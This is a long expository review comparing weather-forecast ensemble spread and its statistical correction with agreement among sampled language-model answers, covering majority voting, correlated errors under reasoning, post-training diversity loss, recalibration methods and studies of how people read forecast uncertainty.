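Majority voting turns a moderate preference into near certainty. Suppose a model picks the right option 30% of the time, one wrong option 50% of the time, and two other wrong options 10% of the time each. A majority vote among 64 samples is then right only about 3% of the time. If the first two probabilities are swapped, voting raises accuracy from 50% to about 97%. In a test where 60% of questions are like the first example and 40% are like the second, voting lowers accuracy on most questions but raises average accuracy from 38% to about 41%.

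*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports a similar result for two small models on GPQA. A vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. On the questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, which was lower than Llama's figure for low-agreement questions.

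Voting can also fail because no answer has much support, which is a less serious problem for a display. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with about a billion parameters or fewer on maths problems. On 3% to 10.5% of problems, the model answered correctly at temperature 0, but a vote among five samples chose a wrong answer. In 80% to 90% of these cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. Showing those votes would clearly warn the user, whereas a self-consistent error looks the same as a reliable answer.

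### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how this changes their errors, using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in size or training can't explain the results. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from each of eight model set-ups on 1,171 problems, 74,944 samples in all. Four of the set-ups were the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, and the rest used other models.

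The main measure is the collision index, which is the chance that two different wrong samples for the same problem, picked at random, give the same answer. If there are n wrong samples and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then:

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The sum is over the different wrong answers. Suppose three of eight samples are right and the five wrong ones split into groups of two, two and one. The index is then (2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.2.

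| How the five wrong samples split | Collision index | Result of a vote against three right samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.2 | Right answer wins |
| 4, 1 | 0.6 | Wrong answer wins |
| 5 | 1.0 | Wrong answer wins |

All three cases have the same number of right samples. The vote depends on whether the wrong ones coincide.

Althoubi also counted the problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right. When most samples are right, the right answer wins whatever the others say, so these are the problems on which the distribution of errors could matter. The count includes problems with no right sample, which no vote can rescue. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

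| Problem set | Collision index, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Problems with fewer than half of samples right, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| GPQA (graduate science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
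| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |

The 32B version changed in the same direction on every set. Across all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the collision index and cut the average share of problems with mostly wrong samples from 36.9% to 13.6%.

Both changes can happen together because they concern different problems. Out of 100 problems, most samples are wrong on about 37 without reasoning and on about 14 with it. On the other 23, most samples are now right, so voting is no longer needed to find the right answer. On the remaining 14, the wrong samples agree with one another more, so the right answer is less likely to win with a minority of the samples. One plausible reason is that careful reasoning removes slips such as arithmetic errors, which tend to give scattered results, but not mistaken beliefs about the problem. Careful reasoning from the same mistaken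 belief leads to the same wrong answer.

To check whether the remaining problems were simply harder ones with a tempting wrong answer, Althoubi used only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong samples. The collision index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the typical increase was almost as large. The evidence is limited to two versions of one model. For several problem sets, the margin of error on the increase includes zero, so the case depends on the consistent direction of the results.

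The two effects roughly cancel, so voting helps about as much with reasoning as without it. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, both for the four set-ups with reasoning and for the four without. In a display of spread, users of a reasoning model would see fewer wrong answers, but agreement would be a somewhat poorer guide to which answers were wrong. On the four sets other than MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement for Qwen3 8B fell from 0.869 with reasoning off to 0.805 with it on, and the 32B version showed a similar drop.

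Althoubi suggests that this concentration of errors explains why agreement failed as a signal in Bahuguna's tests. It may, but reasoning mode can't be the original cause, since Bahuguna's models were not trained for long reasoning. Even with reasoning off, two wrong samples from Qwen3 8B gave the same answer 65% of the time on GPQA, so reasoning strengthened an existing tendency.

### How training narrows the range of answers

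Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example answers, human preferences or tasks that software can check. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this further training, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. When base models answered without step-by-step reasoning, their agreement shares were well calibrated in nearly all experiments, even for models with under a billion parameters. Many of the models with further training were overconfident.

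The difference makes sense given what each kind of training optimises. Suppose a model can't tell whether the answer to a certain type of question is A or B, and A is right 60% of the time. Let p be the probability that the model answers A. Training on text minimises the average of −ln(probability of the right answer):

loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At p = 0.9 it is 0.98. Training on text therefore pushes the agreement share towards the rate at which the answer is right. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. Now suppose the developer instead gives the model one point for each right answer:

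reward = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The reward is highest at p = 1, where the model always answers A. Its samples then agree completely, even on the 40% of questions where A is wrong. Real training usually stops short of this extreme, but it still moves p toward 1.

Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they choose, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this can vastly over-represent the majority's preference. In the standard theory, if the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the trained model's odds of giving the first are the odds that people prefer it, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If 60% of people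 prefer the first answer, the odds that people prefer it are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the model's odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives that answer 98% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of a 7B Mistral model and found that the one trained on preferences was badly calibrated, while the base model and one trained only on example answers did better. But further training doesn't always cause overconfidence. On school maths with step-by-step reasoning, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a slim majority of the samples, so agreement among the samples understated its accuracy.

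Training on checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, also narrows the choice between right solutions. According to *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), this training most strengthens the right solutions that the model already found likely. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added this training to two existing models. They drew 128 continuations from each of 200 points partway through maths solutions and grouped them by meaning. After the training, the largest group's share rose by 3 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 3 12B, and semantic entropy fell for both.

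In another of their experiments, models had to find a way through mazes. The same type of training raised the success rate from 7.6% to 13.0%. But when the software blocked every move into a wall, the model without this training solved 62.6% of the mazes, while the model with it solved only 39.2%. The training had taught the model to avoid illegal moves, but also to stick to fewer of the legal routes. These results concern the variety of routes and partial solutions, and don't directly measure how often a model gives the same wrong final answer every time.

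In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through each stage of training for Olmo 3, a 7B model whose developers published the intermediate versions. They measured how much 16 outputs for the same prompt differed in meaning and averaged the results over 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

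| Version | Example answers | Human or model preferences | Checkable tasks | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Direct answers | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Checkable tasks only | none | none | one stage | 93% |

These results complicate the argument about rewards. Training with rewards alone left most of the diversity intact. The largest loss came from training on example answers, which for the reasoning version came from just two other models. The loss was partly beneficial because some of the answers that disappeared were wrong.

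Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off reasoning did not restore the lost diversity in Olmo 3. This seems to conflict with Althoubi's results, but Karouzos and colleagues measured differences among all answers, right and wrong, while the collision index covers only the wrong ones. On two sets of maths problems, they also found that final answers were less logically consistent with one another when reasoning was off. They attribute this to more varied wrong answers, which fits Althoubi's finding.

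Narrowing is common but not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary too much, and that further training can correct either too much or too little variety. Training on tasks with checkable answers can limit which problems a model is able to solve in many attempts, but it doesn't always. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites studies in which base models eventually solved more problems than their trained versions. But in *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to write program specifications solved 96.3% of its test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the model it started from.

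### The comparison with shared model error

A weather ensemble has the same weakness when all its members share a faulty formula. Suppose every member calculates rain over mountains with a formula that gives 5 mm too little. A shared error of b adds b² to the expected squared error of a reliable ensemble with M members and spread σ:

expected squared error of the ensemble mean = b² + (1 + 1/M) σ²

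With b = 5 mm, σ = 1 mm and 50 members, the typical error is 5.1 mm, five times the spread. Adding members reduces only the σ²/M part, which is already tiny. The spread reflects the differences forecasters introduced between the members, but b is the same for every member. This is one reason forecasters also perturb the model's physics or combine several models.

Repeated sampling from a language model varies only the choice of tokens. Every sample uses the same wording of the question and the same weights, which hold whatever the model learned about aluminium. Full agreement among the samples therefore shows that the model strongly favours one answer to that wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also varied the wording and compared Llama 2's base model with its chat version. Rewording consistently accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers than in the base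 model's, so samples drawn with a single wording miss more of the uncertainty in the version that people use.

A shared error is harder to correct in an AI model's answers than in weather forecasts. Forecasters can often estimate the error from past forecasts and subtract it, because a formula that gave too little rain last month will probably do so again. Developers can estimate how often unanimous answers are wrong, say 20% of the time, and report 80% confidence instead of 100%, but that correction applies equally to every unanimous answer and doesn't identify the wrong ones. Rewording the question or asking other models adds variation, but the answers may still agree if the models all learned the same mistake about aluminium from the same web pages.

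## Can a misleading spread be corrected?

Forecasters correct a misleading spread by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed. Developers can correct the share of a language model's sampled answers that agree in the same way, if they have enough questions with known answers that resemble the ones users ask. The corrected share can match the model's accuracy on average, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when all the samples agree in both cases.

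### How forecasters correct an ensemble

Statistical correction is a key part of forecasting at many national weather services, according to Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*. In the ECMWF training lecture *Post-Processing of Ensemble Forecasts*, Stockdale (2024) notes that ECMWF leaves most of this correction to its users.

Ensemble forecasts of temperature near the ground often need their spread corrected. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that ECMWF's physics ensemble had too little spread over land in 2022. The ratio of spread to error was 0.65 to 0.7 at short range and about 0.88 at five days. This ratio is sensitive to which dataset researchers treat as the truth, which may be why another evaluation found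 too much spread at one day.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) introduced a widely used correction in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. It replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution. For ensembles with interchangeable members, the formulas are:

corrected mean = a + b × ensemble mean

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

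Forecasters find the values of a, b, c and d that would have given the best average CRPS for recent forecasts, scored against the observations that followed, and apply them to today's ensemble. The values a and b correct consistent errors in the mean. The value c adds the same amount of uncertainty every day, and d sets how much that day's spread counts. If c is 0 and d is 1, the variance needs no correction.

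Suppose past forecasts give a = −1, b = 1, c = 1.5 and d = 0.75, and today's ensemble has a mean of 10 °C and a spread of 1 °C. The corrected mean is 9 °C. The corrected variance is 1.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25, so the corrected spread is 1.5 °C. The table also shows a day with twice the raw spread. The last column assumes that d is 0 and c is 3.375, which gives the same average variance if the two kinds of day are equally common.

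| Day | Raw spread | Corrected spread | Corrected spread if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 1 °C | 1.5 °C | 1.84 °C |
| Unsettled | 2 °C | 2.12 °C | 1.84 °C |

When d = 0, the corrected forecast gives every day the same uncertainty, whatever the ensemble's spread. The regression gives d = 0 when spread and error were unrelated in the past forecasts. The corrected forecast can still be reliable on average, but it no longer distinguishes risky days from safe ones.

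Gneiting and colleagues tested the method on two-day forecasts from the University of Washington's ensemble, which had five members at the time. They gave each member its own weight, because each started from different data, and refitted the regression daily to the 40 most recent forecasts. The truth should fall within the range of five members in four cases out of six, or 66.7% of the time. For temperature, it fell within that range only 28.7% of the time. The corrected intervals contained the truth 68.6% of the time and were about twice as wide as the original range.

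### What correction can cost

A cruder method multiplies every day's spread by the same factor. Jewson, Ambaum and Ziehmann explain in *Singular vector ensemble forecasting systems and the prediction of flow dependent uncertainty* that if the average spread is too small and its day-to-day variation is meaningless, this method corrects the average but makes the meaningless variation larger. The average and the variation therefore need separate corrections, which c and d provide.

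Correcting the variation in spread usually means shrinking it. In *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, Hopson examined forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of the flow of the Brahmaputra. Correction made the relationship between spread and error as reliable as in a perfect ensemble, but lost potential information in the varying spread. An earlier abstract on the same two ensembles, *Verifying and Postprocesing the Ensemble Spread-Error Relationship* (Hopson, Knievel and colleagues, 2013), described the corrected spread more favorably, as informative.

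In the example above, the raw spread doubles between the two days, but the corrected spread rises by only 41%. By Houtekamer's formula, the correlation between spread and error could reach 0.39 for a perfect ensemble with the raw spreads, but only 0.22 for one with the corrected spreads. This drop is harmless because the errors varied less than the raw spread suggested.

Correction can also discard useful information. For a forecast of air pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia on 25 May 2000, Gneiting and colleagues' regression gave the ensemble variance a weight of d = 0.00. In the 40 forecasts used to fit it, the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was 0.11. Over the full six months it was 0.33, so spread was informative in general, but 40 forecasts were too few for the regression to detect this.

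A correction that works on average can fail in extreme cases. Wessel and colleagues applied the regression to ECMWF's forecasts and examined record-breaking heat. Correction reduced the share of records hotter than every ensemble member from 39–45% to 9–16%. But it went too far in three-day forecasts, where records occurred 48% more often than the raw probabilities implied and 28% less often than the corrected ones implied. The researchers suggest that a normal distribution gives too much probability to record temperatures.

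### Mapping the agreement share to accuracy

The closest equivalent for a language model starts with questions that have known answers. The developer samples ten answers to each question, then records what share of them gave the most common answer and whether that answer was right. The assistant can then display the accuracy observed at each level of agreement instead of the share itself. On the GPQA science questions, 59% of GPT-4.1's unanimous answers were right, so the assistant would display 59% for a unanimous answer instead of 100%.

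*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes three standard ways to make this conversion. Histogram binning sorts past answers into groups by confidence and uses each group's accuracy. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. If answers with eight of ten samples in agreement were right 60% of the time and answers with nine of ten only 50%, it merges the two groups. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

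corrected log-odds = a × log-odds of the raw share + b

With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a share of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a share of 0.7 becomes 0.48. A share of 1 has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to cap it first, for instance at 0.99.

The values of a and b need to come from the model's own record. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied fixed values from earlier work, a = √3 and b = 0, to averaged forecasts by language models. The adjustment, which turns 70% into 81%, is based on the theory that models hedge too much. It made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

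Conversions based on a model's own record can greatly reduce expected calibration error, the usual measure. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the confidence that seven models stated in words. Platt scaling cut the error from 0.299 to 0.034 but left the AUROC at 0.610, because a curve that always rises preserves the order of the scores. Isotonic regression cut the error to 0.009 and raised the AUROC to 0.644, because it merges groups that are in the wrong order, which removes some ranking mistakes. The same mathematics applies to an agreement share.

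Isotonic regression can also remove most of the distinctions between answers, much as a small d does for weather. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested it on the stated confidence of eleven small models. The regression reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one, so every answer got the same figure.

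Sometimes the share of sampled answers that agree needs little correction. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) measured agreement across 100 samples from open reasoning models. The calibration error averaged 0.037 on maths problems and 0.144 on science and general-knowledge questions.

A correction can fail badly on questions unlike those it was based on. In Wang, Wang and Yang's medical tests, Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were right about 87% of the time on exam questions, but only 21% of the time on the expert-level set. A developer who used the exam questions to correct the share of samples that agree would display about 87% for unanimous answers on both sets.

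Even a correction based on the right questions gives every unanimous answer the same figure, so it doesn't help a user decide which of those answers to check.

### Changing the temperature

A developer could also try to widen the spread by raising the temperature. In the bridge example, raising it from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. If answers like A are right about half the time, the agreement share is roughly calibrated at a temperature of 2.

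But A remains the most likely answer at every temperature, so if A is wrong, the most common sampled answer will still usually be wrong. With two possible answers, the probability of the more likely one can't fall below 50%, even if the model is right less often than that. The calculation also assumes that one token decides the answer. In a long chain of reasoning, a higher temperature affects every step and can introduce new mistakes.

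Moderate changes to the sampling temperature may make little difference. Zollo and colleagues drew the samples for their calibration method at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and found no significant effect on the results. Developers can't make such changes if the model's temperature is fixed.

Applying a temperature to the finished confidence scores also can't bring high confidence below one half. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, temperature scaling cut one small model's calibration error only from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.030. The model was very confident but often wrong, and only Platt scaling could lower its confidence past that limit.

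### Perturbing the question

Forecasters perturb the starting conditions of an ensemble. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is to reword the question or reorder the information that comes with it. Suppose a developer writes five versions of a question and draws ten samples for each. All the samples for three of the versions give A, and all the samples for the other two give B. The agreement share is 1 within each version but 0.6 across all 50 samples.

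In Ding's test, shuffling the options often changed the models' most common answer, so shuffling can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. But it also made the answers less accurate, so some of the added spread may come from errors caused by the shuffling itself.

Spread can also come from answers that differ in wording but not in meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about a patient. With one wording of the prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". With another wording that contains the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their combined probability is 0.60 each time.

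Dixon adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then uses cases with known probabilities to correct the totals. In tests with two language models, the corrected probabilities were largely stable when he reworded the prompt, though the order of the evidence still affected them. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities and a list of possible outcomes fixed in advance, so it suits a triage system better than a general assistant.

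Perturbing the question doesn't reliably help with hard questions. Hayes and colleagues tested several sampling methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including SPUQ, which both perturbs the question and draws samples. On difficult questions, all the methods were close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and drawing more samples did not help. They worked as expected on easy questions with short answers.

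Developers also have no obvious way to decide how much to change a question. Forecasters match their perturbations to the estimated error in the analysis, but a user's question contains no measurement error. A developer could collect the ways real users ask the same thing, although two similar questions may call for different answers.

### Pooling several models

Pooling weather models can reduce the error as well as widen the spread. Stockdale's lecture includes a comparison of a single-model and a multi-model ensemble on seasonal forecasts of above-normal temperature. Both ensembles had 54 members, so the benefit could not come from ensemble size. The score, which measured improvement over always giving the historical frequency, was 0.170 for the single model and 0.222 for the several models together.

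Correcting a single ensemble sometimes works better than pooling several. In forecasts of near-surface temperature across the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2008–09, ECMWF's fully corrected ensemble had a smaller error from about the fifth day than a pool of four ensembles corrected only for bias. Stockdale concludes that pooling and correction work best together, but that one well-tuned ensemble is enough for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead.

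For language models, the simplest version is to ask several models the same question and count their votes. Suppose model X's sampled answers are unanimous on each of 1,000 questions, and X is right on 900 and wrong on 100. Model Y gives the same wrong answer as X on 24 of the 100 questions X gets wrong and disagrees with X on the other 76. Y also disagrees with X on 90 of the 900 questions X gets right.

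| | X right | X wrong | Share of X's answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y agrees | 810 | 24 | 3% |
| Y disagrees | 90 | 76 | 46% |

Sampling X alone would give a 10% error rate for the whole group, so adding Y separates the answers far better than any correction to X's agreement share could. These numbers are hypothetical, but Tan and colleagues found that other models usually don't repeat a model's consistent errors every time.

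The benefit shrinks if Y shares more of X's errors or is often wrong when X is right. Ding found confident errors in models from more than one provider. The vote share can be miscalibrated, like one model's agreement share. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses the same tools, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression, to correct the votes of a panel of AI agents. The correction needs questions with known answers, and the developer has to repeat it when a model joins or leaves the panel.

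### Answer sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction produces a range or a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI weather ensembles in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*. They start with the range between the ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles and widen it by some padding at each end. In the simplest version, they update the padding after each outcome:

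new padding = old padding + η × (miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the range adjusts. If η is 0.5 °C, a miss widens the range by 0.45 °C at each end, and a hit narrows it by 0.05 °C at each end. One miss therefore balances nine hits, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10% even if the original ensemble was poor.

Asch and colleagues made a separate adjustment for each variable, place and forecast length. For three ensembles in 2022–2024, coverage typically took only days to come within one percentage point of the target. The method guarantees coverage on average over time, but not during extreme weather. Coverage in extreme weather improved but still often fell short, especially for rain.

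For a language model, the developer can work out a fixed threshold instead. Suppose she has 99 questions with known answers and records the share of samples that gave the right answer to each one. She sorts these shares from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the threshold. If it is 20%, the assistant shows every answer that at least 20% of the samples gave. For the bridge question, it would show A and B but not C. If new questions come from the same source as the 99, the answers shown will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average.

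The coverage guarantee can hold without being useful. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave a unanimous wrong answer in about 21% of its sets of samples, so the right option had no votes. To reach 90% coverage, the vote threshold would have to be zero, and the assistant would show all four options for every question. For a question without fixed options, it would have to include answers that the model never gave.

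Average coverage can also hide large differences between questions. If coverage is 98% on the easy five sixths of questions and only 50% on the hard sixth, the overall figure is still 90%. People asking hard questions are the most likely to need the warning.

### The shortage of checked answers

All these corrections except changing the wording or sampling temperature need known outcomes, at least for the assistant to show a reliable percentage. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day. Gneiting and colleagues had 56,489 temperature observations from just 102 days of forecasts. ECMWF also runs its current model on dates from the past 20 years, so users can correct a new version without waiting years to see how accurate its forecasts are.

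People ask AI assistants about subjects as different as tax rules and chest pain, and usually nobody records whether the answers were right. A developer who checks 100 answers can estimate an assistant's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. To estimate it that precisely for each of 20 subjects at each of five levels of agreement among the sampled answers, she would have to check 10,000 answers, and she would have to repeat the work for each new model. She could test the new model on old questions with known answers, as ECMWF runs its current forecasting model on past dates, but the new model may have seen those answers in training.

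Zollo and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require known answers. For each of a few hundred questions, they draw two samples and record only whether they agree. They use these results to learn to predict from a single answer how often the model would repeat it. Their predictions had an average calibration error of 0.083, compared with 0.268 for stated confidence.

This saves samples, but it corrects the score towards agreement instead of accuracy. Suppose the method predicts 90% agreement for a group of answers, the actual agreement is 88%, and 60% of the answers are right. The prediction is only 2 points too high for agreement but 30 points too high for accuracy. When Zollo and colleagues used known answers instead, the calibration error on science and general-knowledge questions was 0.064, about half that of the label-free method.

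They also tested a version of their method that adjusts token probabilities, fitting it on one set of maths problems and using it on another. The adjustment raised the calibration error from 0.101 to 0.140.

A developer needs other information to tell unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues trained a second model on answers marked right or wrong. It reads a question and one answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right, so it can give different scores to two answers even when each was unanimous for its question. Its AUROC was 0.863 on new answers from the seven models whose answers it was trained on, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and averaged 0.814 on thirteen other models. For four of those thirteen, its calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. The researchers cut the error to about 0.05 or 0.06 by recalibrating it with 100 checked answers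 from each of the four.

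## How do people read the spread of a weather forecast?

People without training in statistics usually make better decisions when a forecast includes the chance of an outcome than when it gives a single number, and they tend to trust the forecast more. Drawings of spread are less dependable, because viewers often mistake features of the drawing for features of the weather. Most of the evidence comes from students playing simplified games, so it is better evidence of how people understand a display than of what they do in a real storm.

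### Probabilities and the decision to salt a road

Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues use a computer game to study decisions based on weather forecasts. The player manages a road maintenance company and decides each day whether to salt the roads, which costs $1,000. If the roads are unsalted and the temperature falls to 32°F or below, the company pays a $6,000 penalty. When the chance of freezing is p, not salting costs 6,000p dollars on average. The player should therefore salt when 6,000p is more than 1,000, which means when p is at least 17%.

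*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation that Joslyn supervised, describes a version in which 304 students each played 120 days for small cash prizes. Everyone saw the forecast low temperature. One group saw nothing else, and two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group got advice from a program that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached 17%. The average forecast error was 3.3°F on half the days and 6.5°F on the other half.

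The table covers students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The shortfall is how much worse their decisions were than the best possible ones. It is calculated from the chance of freezing, so luck doesn't affect it.

| Shown with the temperature | Shortfall per day, accurate forecasts | Shortfall per day, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
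| Advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Both groups that saw the chance of freezing did significantly better than the group that saw only the temperature. The two halves of the game used the same series of forecast temperatures, but in the inaccurate half the chance of freezing never fell below 26%, so the right choice was to salt every day. Students who saw only temperatures had no direct way to know the risk had risen.

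The advice reflected the higher risk, but students who received it did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc suggests they may have distrusted it because nobody had explained the threshold behind it and because it often recommended salting on nights that turned out not to freeze.

Even with the probabilities, the students' decisions were far from ideal. Those who saw percentages and described a cut-off said they started salting at about 31% on average, well above 17%. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw a chance of freezing mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students with percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. In the accurate half, students with percentages did better because they salted less often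 when the risk was low.

### Trust after a forecast fails

Students who saw the accurate forecasts first trusted them more if they also saw the chance of freezing. When the errors doubled, trust fell in every group. LeClerc concludes that trust fell less with probabilities, but his analysis found no significant difference between the groups in how far trust fell. His results show more clearly that trust was higher with probabilities throughout.

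For students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference to trust or decisions, even after the forecasts improved. They rated the accurate forecasts 2.4 out of 5 on average, while students who began with those same forecasts rated them 2.9. Early inaccurate forecasts can therefore cancel the benefit of showing uncertainty, at least over a few months of simulated forecasts.

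*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) provides better evidence that probabilities protect trust. In a game, 398 students used snow forecasts based on historical records to decide whether schools should close. They lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open in at least six inches of snow, so the best rule was to close when the chance of that much snow exceeded one in three. Half the students saw this chance as well as the predicted depth. They made better decisions than the rest, and inaccurate forecasts damaged their trust less.

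*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), a study of road-salting decisions, gives two likely reasons. A forecast of 35°F with a 20% chance of freezing seems less wrong after a freezing night than a forecast of 35°F alone. People also know that forecasts are uncertain, so one that admits it may seem more honest. Answers from LeClerc's students support the second point. Among those who saw only temperatures and described a cut-off, the most common was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, which suggests they had added their own safety margin.

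People may also ignore warnings after several false alarms. According to Burgeno and Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found that adding probabilities preserved trust better than reducing the number of false alarms, and made people more likely to follow warnings.

These benefits seem to depend on accurate probabilities. In an earlier experiment by Burgeno and Joslyn, the predicted event happened half the time whatever probability the students saw, and adding the probabilities to the forecast had no effect. Showing users the share of a model's sampled answers that agree might therefore not help them if that share is badly calibrated, even if they understand it.

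### The same hurricane as a cone or a set of tracks

The best-known picture of forecast uncertainty is the US National Hurricane Center's cone, which surrounds a storm's predicted path and widens with time. Forecasters draw circles along the path, each large enough to contain two thirds of their errors at that lead time over the past five years, and the cone encloses all the circles. Its width therefore depends on past errors, not on how far the ensemble members for the current storm diverge.

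Many people don't know that a hurricane forecast cone doesn't show the storm's size, or that the storm's centre is expected to leave the cone about a third of the time. Skeptical Science's *Building a better hurricane 'cone of uncertainty'* describes a University of Miami survey, led by Scotney Evans, in which nearly half of more than 2,800 Florida residents assumed that the cone showed every path the hurricane might take.

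The main alternative to a cone is to draw a set of possible storm tracks. In 2016, Ruginski and colleagues compared tracks with three kinds of cone and with a single line. According to seminar slides by Padilla, one of the researchers, 200 students rated the damage they expected at an offshore oil platform from 1 to 7. On the centre line, they expected more damage later in the forecast than earlier when they saw any of the cones, but less when they saw tracks. The response to tracks makes more sense, because a storm of constant strength is less likely to hit any particular spot as its path becomes more uncertain.

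The likely cause is that many students took the widening cone to mean a growing storm. *Uncertainty Visualization by Representative Sampling from Prediction Ensembles* (Liu, Boone and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 70% of those who saw a cone said the storm was getting larger, compared with 31% of those who saw tracks.

Estimates of damage combine the chance of a hit with the storm's size and strength. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) therefore asked about size and strength separately. They told 179 students to assume that the hurricane would reach the platform, gave them its starting size or wind speed, and asked what that size or speed would be on arrival. Neither display gave any reason to expect a change. When the platform was on the centre line, students who saw the cone chose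 a size 0.69 steps higher on a nine-step scale than those who saw tracks, and a wind speed 0.85 steps higher. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group and 39% of the track group said the display showed the hurricane growing.

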